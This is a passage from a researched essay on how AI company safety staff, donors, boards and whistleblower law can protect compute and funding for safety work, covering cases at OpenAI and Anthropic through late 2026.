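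A similar campaign failed in early 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI over the deal but praised Altman and the team in her announcement, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*.

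Computing budgets are harder to influence than either contract. Employees can see whether their company has signed a deal, but usually not how many chips another team received last week. Leadership can also claim to have met a vague demand for "more safety compute" by relabelling existing work. A joint demand about resources would be more likely to succeed if employees could check whether it had been met. For example, staff could ask leadership to publish safety's share of computing every quarter, using a fixed definition, or to let a safety team use a stated number of chips without further approval. They would also need model builders to sign, since the chips would come from their teams.

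### The exit agreements

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, had refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

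Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not enforce their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

These agreements threatened to penalize employees for speaking out after they left but did little to stop them from leaving, so leadership could lose its critics without hearing from them again. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because an employee deciding whether to talk to a reporter could not know that it wouldn't. It also made broken promises about resources easier to hide, since the people who knew how many chips a safety team had received were often about to leave.

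In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared risk-related confidential information after other processes had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In the text reproduced by VentureBeat, they argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it deals with illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In the US Senate letter that July, five senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether it followed these practices itself.

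### What whistleblower law protects

California has since passed a law, SB 53, aimed at some of these gaps. In force since January 2026, it forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or to use contracts to stop them. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many safety staff but probably not most model builders. It covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

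The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

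A broken budget promise would not normally qualify. A safety team that was promised 20% of the compute and received 2% would struggle to show that the shortfall creates a specific danger. It would have a better case if the shortfall, or what the company said about it, violated SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if the framework set a minimum amount of compute for testing, providing less could be a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. An executive who announced that safety teams had received 20% when they had received 2% might break this rule, unless the executive made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

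OpenAI's 2023 pledge fits neither situation well. It came before the law, and it had no schedule, so an employee could hardly prove that a statement about upholding it was false. Staff who want legal protection for a future earmark should therefore ask leadership to write it into the company's safety framework with an amount and a date. Leadership may refuse because of that protection, but staff would then at least learn how firm the promise was.

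Federal law adds little protection for now. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Solender reported in September 2026 that Republican leaders in the House were not treating AI as urgent and that the House had only four sitting days left before the November election. Existing securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. This could cover an employee who reports a false figure for safety spending, if the company gave investors the figure and the amount was large enough to matter to them.

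EU rules are broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects workers who have reasonable grounds for their report. They may go public if the authorities fail to act, or if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed an EU code of practice that commits them to giving the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, such as staff, money and computing power. This commitment is closer to the subject of a budget dispute than anything in SB 53. But the code is voluntary and doesn't specify how much is appropriate, and it is unclear how much European law would help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

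### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs that autumn in a dispute about how they had handled information. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

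OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link the misconduct to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

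The three published a four-page letter on 8 October and gave their accounts on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets these accounts side by side. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The Information had published an article about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, and the three denied leaking those concerns to it.

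Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence, and OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private. Korbak's and Wang's accounts suggest that the company did raise specific conduct with them, which partly supports its claim that this was about information. Korbak tied his dismissal to METR, but OpenAI's statement to Fortune did not. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI enforced a real rule more strictly against people whose work had become inconvenient.

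SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is correct, because METR is not among the recipients it lists. Whatever the motive, OpenAI lost two people who understood the Hugging Face incident in detail. The former employees wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) about a similar "chilling effect" on research into the risks of very powerful AI. A dismissal can silence a team more effectively than a resignation, because leadership chooses who goes and those who stay may not know which rule to avoid breaking.

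### Staying or resigning

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same week the dismissals became public, though no reporting connects the two. He had led transparency work on the safety team, including the safety reports that accompany major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", which he thought guaranteed periodic failures that would get larger as systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees.

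OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It had begun much of this work after the July break-in, so Robinson's resignation cannot have caused it, and the company announced no new budget or staff in response. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that OpenAI shelved a planned launch of its Astra model that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. On this evidence, the employees who stayed and ran those tests had more effect on the release schedule that week than Robinson did by resigning.

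Coxon's resignation post reached a far larger audience, with more than 100 million views within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), it helped unite three senators with very different views of AI behind one bill. Giving up his shares made his warning more believable, since people rarely give up that much money to exaggerate. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he gave up less influence inside the company than a long-serving colleague would have. One senior Democrat also told Solender that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. There is no sign that the episode changed how Anthropic divides its chips.

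The case for staying is strongest in a company with few safety staff. If the company allocates chips by headcount, a team of ten that loses three people loses 30% of its share of compute. Leadership may leave the posts vacant or fill them with people who make fewer requests. Staff who stay can test unreleased models, and they can check directly whether the company keeps its promises, whereas former employees have to rely on leaks.

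Safety staff also have good reasons to leave. Many people who quit over a company's carelessness do so mainly because they find the place unpleasant to work in and expect to do better research elsewhere, rather than to protest. A researcher whom leadership has given too few chips may lose little by moving to a company that will provide more, as Jan Leike did when he joined Anthropic in 2024. Leaving also stops a company from using a respected person's name to reassure recruits and legislators.

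Hirschman thought that people in this position tend to stay too long. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, a safety researcher who resigns will still be harmed if the company causes a disaster. As the organisation gets worse, staying to prevent further harm can seem more important. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, and he noticed that this reasoning could easily excuse a wish to keep one's job. Safety staff can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as two refused requests for a test they consider essential, and telling a trusted colleague. If several people adopt the same condition and leadership knows about it, the plan also becomes a threat that may work without anyone resigning.

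### Leaving to found a rival

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. This is the clearest case of a departure from OpenAI changing who controls resources. People who had needed other executives' approval for their projects could now decide how to divide a company's compute, including how much went to safety. Anthropic estimated that share at about 6% of its research and development compute in the week it measured.

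The founders also created another competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reported that without the rivalry between the two companies, the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 1% of it for safety. Its most safety-minded staff leave and start a rival, which grows to the same size and uses 6%. Safety compute across both companies rises sevenfold, from 10 units to 70, while compute for everything else nearly doubles, from 990 to 1,930. The departure could still do more harm than good if the rivalry brings dangerous models several years closer, or if the first company cuts its safety work to keep up.

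The departures also removed committed people from OpenAI, as Hirschman's theory would predict. But their new company gave those who stayed another place to work, and the dispute over Brockman's donations suggests that having that option can strengthen complaints at OpenAI years later. Employees can also threaten to leave for a less cautious rival. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

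Few safety researchers could now start a frontier AI company as Anthropic's founders did, because training models near the frontier takes enormous sums. Ilya Sutskever raised billions of dollars for Safe Superintelligence, which he cofounded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, but its chief executive left for Meta the following year. Founders who raise such sums also take on investors, who may not share their priorities either.

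## Safety money held outside the company: foundations, donors and staff shares

Foundations, private donors and employees with valuable shares can pay for safety work without approval from an AI company's executives. Their money supports research at universities and nonprofits, outside tests of new models, and the salaries of people who have left a company in frustration. This money is not subject to the company's quarterly budget decisions, but it can still end up being spent on things other than safety. The legal form of a gift determines who may change its purpose and who has standing (the right to bring a particular claim before a court) to challenge an improper change.

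### Four ways to tie money to a purpose

A restricted gift is a donation to a charity for a purpose that the donor sets out in writing. If a donor gives a university $10 million for research on detecting deception in AI models, the university owns the money but must use it for that research. In most American states, the university can change the purpose if the donor agrees in writing. Otherwise it has to ask a court, which will usually agree only if the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful.

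The state's attorney general can enforce the restriction, but the donor often cannot. In 1997 Connecticut's supreme court held that a foundation had no standing to sue the University of Bridgeport over scholarship money for nursing students, even though the university had closed its nursing programme. Some courts have since treated donors more favourably, especially those who wrote a remedy into the gift, such as sending the money to a different university if the first one misuses it.

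A charitable trust is a legal duty to use assets for the charitable purpose for which they were given or held. In the standard case, a donor transfers assets to trustees, who cannot change the purpose themselves unless the trust document allows it. The attorney general or any trustee can enforce the trust, and in many states the donor can too. A court may find that a trust exists even without a formal document if the donor clearly intended to create one, which makes the idea attractive to donors who did not put enough in writing when they gave.

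A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity known as a sponsor, such as Fidelity Charitable. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, sometimes after many years. The sponsor legally owns the money but nearly always follows the donor's lawful advice, since donors would otherwise take their next gift elsewhere. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority and the donor has real authority. Neither is obliged to use the money for safety, so a donor who opened the account to fund alignment research can recommend grants to other charitable causes instead.

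Under a grant contract, a funder pays for a described project and the recipient accepts conditions. They can agree to change the purpose, and either can sue the other for breach. The funder's most useful power is to stop paying. If a foundation promises a company $30 million for safety research in three equal yearly instalments, and the company spends the first $10 million on something else, the foundation can keep the other $20 million without going to court.

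| Form | Who owns the money | Who may change the purpose | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted gift | The charity | The charity with the donor's consent, or a court | Attorney general, sometimes the donor |
| Charitable trust | The trustees | Usually only a court | Attorney general, a trustee, often the donor |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor | The sponsor, usually on the donor's advice | Attorney general, but only the sponsor's general duties as a charity |
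| Grant contract | The recipient, once paid | Funder and recipient together | Funder or recipient |

Employees are missing from the last column. Courts limit who has standing to sue a charity because it serves the public, and almost anyone could otherwise claim to have been harmed by its mistakes. A researcher loses something important when a project ends because leadership diverted a gift, but the law does not treat the gift as the researcher's. California lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust, but the statute does not mention ordinary staff. Employees of a for-profit company that the charity controls are less directly connected to the charity than its own staff.

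Staff can still send evidence to the attorney general, whose office has many charities to watch and may not act. They would do better to have their team's leader named in the grant contract. Many research funders name a lead scientist and can end or move the grant if that person leaves. A donor could demand the same of an AI company, which would then lose the rest of the money if it pushed out the head of its safety team. The clause would give the team some protection against losing its sponsor, the problem that Superalignment faced after November 2023.

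A company can also hand money to an outside manager. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million for independent alignment research, to be overseen by the UK AI Security Institute through the institute's own grant process (Business Today, 2026). This takes the choice of projects away from the company's executives, but the arrangement ends if the manager shuts down. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and charitable donors set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, began under the independent Meridian Institute. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes later grants.

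### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, while it was a nonprofit. In August 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He had no formal trust document. The court had to decide whether his communications with Altman and Brockman around OpenAI's founding had created a trust and, if so, whether they broke it by restructuring OpenAI so that its nonprofit board no longer had sole control of the business (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

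Musk had made some of his gifts through donor-advised funds, and OpenAI argued that he lacked standing because the funds' sponsors were legally the donors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument before trial, partly because accepting it would have made many charitable trusts harder to enforce. Her ruling helps donors who give through such funds, but not employees.

Musk lost because he sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he at least did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury of nine took less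 than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that he had missed the deadline. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

The ruling covered in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) left open whether emails and conversations between founders can create a charitable trust, whether turning a charity's research into a business breaks one, and what a donor could recover. Musk wanted $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, an end to the for-profit structure and, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman's removal from the board. His expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations and was an hour into his testimony on remedies when the verdict arrived.

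Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he planned to appeal, but no appeals court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date when the limitations period began is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. She said there was enough evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Goldman reported.

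Musk's case against OpenAI shows the risk of funding safety work on a shared understanding. OpenAI changed gradually over several years, and a donor who waits for the worst change before suing may find that the time limit started with an earlier, milder one. A gift agreement that stated how the money must be used and required a yearly report would make a breach obvious and give it a definite date. Musk could also afford to sue, and he had a motive that few donors share because he owned a competing company, xAI. Safety staff at OpenAI would probably not have had standing to sue over the same events. They also could not have used a charitable-trust claim to enforce the 20% compute pledge, because OpenAI had promised its own compute, not a donor's gift.

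### A grant that came with a board seat

Open Philanthropy was a funder backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which could spend the money as it liked. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the grant would fund.

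There is a good case for using a grant to gain a board seat. OpenAI could have offset a restricted gift by moving its own money, but a director votes on the whole budget and sees information that grant reports don't contain. The price was also low by later standards, at $10 million a year, about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017.

That leverage did not last. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the whole grant, and OpenAI no longer needed a donor of Open Philanthropy's size. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, and Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic, which would have made it awkward for him to stay. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. She voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned.

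Critics say that the grant gave money and respectability to a company that went on to speed up the AI race. Its effect on the speed of AI development is hard to separate from that of the far larger investments that followed. Karnofsky's achievements in four years on the board are just as hard to judge, because boards deliberate in private. The grant did not give safety staff a claim on OpenAI's compute that outlasted his term. A donor today would need billions of dollars to be as important to a leading company as Open Philanthropy was to OpenAI in 2017.

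### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now has far more money on paper than any of these donors. It had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started the year with about $14 million. Nearly all the growth came from the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, which gave the Foundation a stake of about 26% in the company.

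Almost none of this is cash. The filing lists about $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The rights depend on the company reaching a valuation milestone (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), which OpenAI has described as a more than tenfold rise in its share price after 15 years. The further shares therefore cannot pay for research on the dangers of the next few models.

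The ordinary shares are easier to use, but the Foundation still has to find a buyer, and an unlisted company usually controls who may buy its shares and when. Selling a large block can push the price down, and every sale shrinks the Foundation's stake. At the filing's valuation, the Foundation would have to sell about 18% of its shares to raise $25 billion, or about 36% if the price halved. It could borrow against the shares instead, but it would have to repay the loan even if their price fell. It cannot count on dividends, because the company lost $12.3 billion from operations in a single quarter.

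The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. Associated Press (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how quickly it would give the money away. The Foundation does not appear to have published a timetable since, or said how it will divide the money between the two causes. It could honour the pledge by splitting the money equally and spending it over ten years, which would give AI resilience $1.25 billion a year, or by giving 90% to health and taking 25 years, which would give AI resilience $100 million a year.

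The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the minimum payout that US law generally requires of private foundations each year. That minimum is about 5% of investment assets, which on $167 billion would be over $8 billion.

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of it came from the People-First AI Fund, which gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The grants were unrestricted and few recipients specialised in technology, so little or none of the money can have gone to reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. A second round in October 2026 gave $50 million to 163 similar groups. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes one of them, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which plans to make its concert archive searchable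 and explore an AI guide for newcomers to jazz.

The Foundation has become much more active in 2026. In March its chair said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, IT之家 reported. This is rapid growth for an organisation that was still looking for a head of grant operations in August, though $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets.

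It is unclear how much of that billion will reduce AI risk. The best available figure comes from *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs the AI resilience programme. He wrote around June that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants in four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. He gave no separate figure for model safety. An equal split would give it a little over $32 million, but nothing suggests that the split was equal.

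Work on pandemics and cybersecurity can also prevent AI disasters, so a generous count would include most of the $130 million. But the full $130 million is roughly what OpenAI lost from operations each day in the second quarter of 2026. Zaremba promised to make the grants public soon. In late November, the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page included announcements about farmers, speech technology and city services, but none named the recipients of AI resilience grants. The Foundation may have approved much more safety funding since June without announcing it.

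Zaremba also wrote that OpenAI's early team had believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. The Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". That view is reasonable, but it gives the Foundation more ways to spend a safety pledge on things that an alignment researcher would not recognise as safety. OpenAI widened the purpose of its promised compute in a similar way.

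### Who decides on the Foundation's grants

Most of the people who direct this money also direct the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* checked. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY joined both in July 2026.

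Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board in September but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer, without a vote. If nobody has left since the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also help to run the company.

Directors of a charity must put its purpose first, but those who also sit on the company's board will find some grants uncomfortable. Suppose an outside group asks the Foundation for $20 million to test whether OpenAI's models hide their abilities, and a bad result could delay a launch. If every director who sits on both boards stepped aside, only Kolter and Christiano would remain. Christiano would also have a conflict if the applicant were the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded.

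The overlap extends to the staff, as three of the five senior hires that Taylor named in March had worked at OpenAI. They know the technology, and Zaremba's long history with the company may help him get information that an outside funder could not. But grant applicants may well hesitate to propose work that would embarrass his former colleagues. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, formed out of concern that OpenAI would not preserve its charitable assets for the public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that nonprofit leaders and watchdogs found the Foundation's governance its most alarming feature.

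Grants, even if made with complete independence, are only part of what the Foundation could do for safety. Its power over the company's board could affect far more safety work than its grants do, if the Foundation chose to use it. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting, told Fortune (2026) that people tend to focus on whether the wealth goes to charity, when it is equally important whether the product itself serves humanity. Tax forms are poorly suited to showing whether the product does so.

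### Shares that Anthropic's staff have promised to give away

Safety staff have little say over the OpenAI Foundation, but many of them own shares, which they can give to any cause they choose. Anthropic has encouraged this more than its competitors. Its cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to match those pledges.

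In its early job advertisements, Anthropic offered to add three shares for every share an employee donated, on up to half of the employee's grant. It later offered one for one, on up to a quarter. Under the early terms, an employee with a grant of 10,000 shares who donated the most that would be matched would give 5,000 and the company would add 15,000, so charity would receive 20,000 shares, twice the original grant. Under the later terms, the employee would give 2,500 and the company would add 2,500, so charity would receive 5,000.

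Matching has several features that OpenAI's compute pledge lacked. It specifies an amount and a recipient, and the company has to act when the employee does. If the offer is part of an employment agreement, the employee may also be able to sue over it, whereas members of the Superalignment team could not sue over missing compute. Shareholders bear the cost because new shares dilute their holdings, so product teams don't immediately lose resources and executives don't have to choose between safety and a launch.

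Staff shares can take years to turn into money. They usually vest gradually over about four years of employment. Before a company lists on a stock exchange, employees can normally sell only when it arranges or permits a sale. Giving shares away may need permission too, and OpenAI reportedly did not let its staff do so until late 2025. After a listing, insiders usually have to wait about six months to sell. If a company listed in January, a donor might sell in July and make a grant in the autumn. The researcher funded by the grant might start work the following year, by which time the company could have released several new models.

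Employees who informally pledge their shares can change their minds until they donate them, and nobody is likely to force them to keep the pledge. Once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, they belong to the sponsor, which typically sells them soon afterwards and waits for the donor's advice on where to give the money. A founder may prefer to create a private foundation, choose its directors and keep more control, but the foundation has to meet the 5% minimum payout. The company's leadership does not decide as a body where the money goes in any of these cases, although some of the largest donors are company leaders.

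The pledges are also for charity in general, and a donor may care more about malaria or farm animals than about AI. If Anthropic's staff gave away $10 billion and 20% went to AI safety, it would receive $2 billion. If they gave it only 2% because they thought their jobs already covered safety, it would receive $200 million. Donors who work at an AI company know better than most which research is missing, but they may be reluctant to pay for an investigation of their own employer.

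### Safety funding that rises and falls with AI companies

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. He expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The estimate covers all causes and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. If 5% of that money went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $2 billion a year.

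Safety money held outside AI companies already pays for scrutiny of them. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Redwood depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny is coming to depend on what the companies are worth. A donor whose fund consists mostly of Anthropic or OpenAI shares has less to give after any finding that frightens investors. If $1 billion of shares fell by 30% because an evaluator reported a serious danger, the donor would have $300 million less for future grants, possibly including grants to that evaluator.

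There is a respectable argument for holding the shares anyway, which philanthropic investors call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and safety money becomes more valuable, but the shares also rise, so the donor has the most to give when it is most needed. Imagine a donor with $100 million of shares that are equally likely to rise to $150 million in a fast world or fall to $50 million in a slow one. Suppose each dollar does three times as much good in the fast world. Measured in slow-world dollars, the two choices are worth:

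Hold: 0.5 × 150 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 × 1 = 250

Sell now: 0.5 × 100 × 3 + 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 200

Selling becomes better than holding if the share price falls when danger rises. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in a way that leads governments to stop the company's launches. The shares would be worth $50 million in the world where safety money does the most good and $150 million in the other. Holding is then worth 150, while selling is still worth 200. Holding also loses its advantage if the danger arrives while the donor is waiting for permission to sell.

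Nobody knows which pattern will hold, and the same company could show both at different times. This uncertainty is a reason to sell part of a holding early, when the rules allow it, especially for donors who fund outside testers. An evaluator with enough cash to operate for three years can publish a damaging result without worrying about its effect on the donor's shares.

Outside money can also strengthen the position of staff who stay at a company, because a funded job elsewhere makes their threat to leave more believable. It is harder for donors to provide the resources those staff lack inside the company. A foundation can rent chips, at a price that AI companies are bidding up, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model unless the company agrees. If donors fund jobs that draw away researchers who have that access, the company may have fewer people able to use any compute it sets aside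 for safety.

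## Boards, trusts and company policies that can bind leadership

An AI company's directors, unlike its donors, can order it to give a safety team chips or access to an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual governing bodies whose job is to stop profit from taking priority over safety, and both have written policies that restrict the release of dangerous models. Four tests help judge whether any of these bodies or policies could protect resources reserved for safety work.

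How far a board or trust can bind leadership depends on who appoints its members, what they can see, who can amend the rules and what the members can compel. Executives will seldom meet much resistance from a committee they chose and can dismiss. Directors who know only what the chief executive tells them cannot check whether a team received its chips. If leadership can rewrite a rule, it lasts only as long as leadership agrees with it. Some bodies can only give advice, while others can stop a launch. Their power may also cover releases and appointments but not budgets, so a board that can replace a chief executive may still have no practical way to move a thousand chips from one team to another.

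### The November 2023 crisis

Few boards have had more formal power over a technology company than OpenAI's had in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole enterprise, chose their own successors and could change its rules by majority vote. Investors had no seats. The board's main weakness was access to information. When it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) attributes the dismissal to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly on AI safety.

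Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was chief executive again within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati signed the staff letter demanding his return, although both had reportedly questioned whether he should lead the company to AGI.

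The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without the people who built its models. Those employees could work elsewhere, and they stood to lose money because the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors had also told them very little about why they dismissed him. The employees' threat to leave protected Altman, although Hirschman expected such threats to restrain managers.

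Dismissing the chief executive is a poor way to enforce a budget. If dismissal would put the whole company at risk, a board will not resort to it over a safety team receiving 2% of the compute instead of 20%. A standing order reserving chips for the team would be easier to use, since nobody would have to choose between the board and the chief executive.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's plans, and each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)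 lists the commitments made to Delaware, and California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains those made to California.

The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only it can give up. But because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, they are largely supervising themselves. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have met this condition about a month before the deadline. California's remedy for the overlap is annual training to remind shared directors that their duty is to the mission, with part of the training given by the company's compliance chief.

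OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safety measures and halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything its directors receive. That is good access by the standards of 2023, but neither Delaware nor California required the company to tell him how it divides its compute.

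The committee's power therefore covers releases and safeguards, not budgets. Its decisions can still require spending. If it demanded monitoring of every training run, for example, leadership would have to provide the chips. Staff could also argue that cutting a safety team's compute is an action relating to safety and so needs the committee's approval. The wording allows that argument, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced any case in which the committee overruled management on resources.

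A less noticed commitment to California gives the Foundation something closer to a budget. The company must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, such as AI models, research and technical tools. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two over what is reasonable, and the company cannot end the commitment without the Foundation's written consent.

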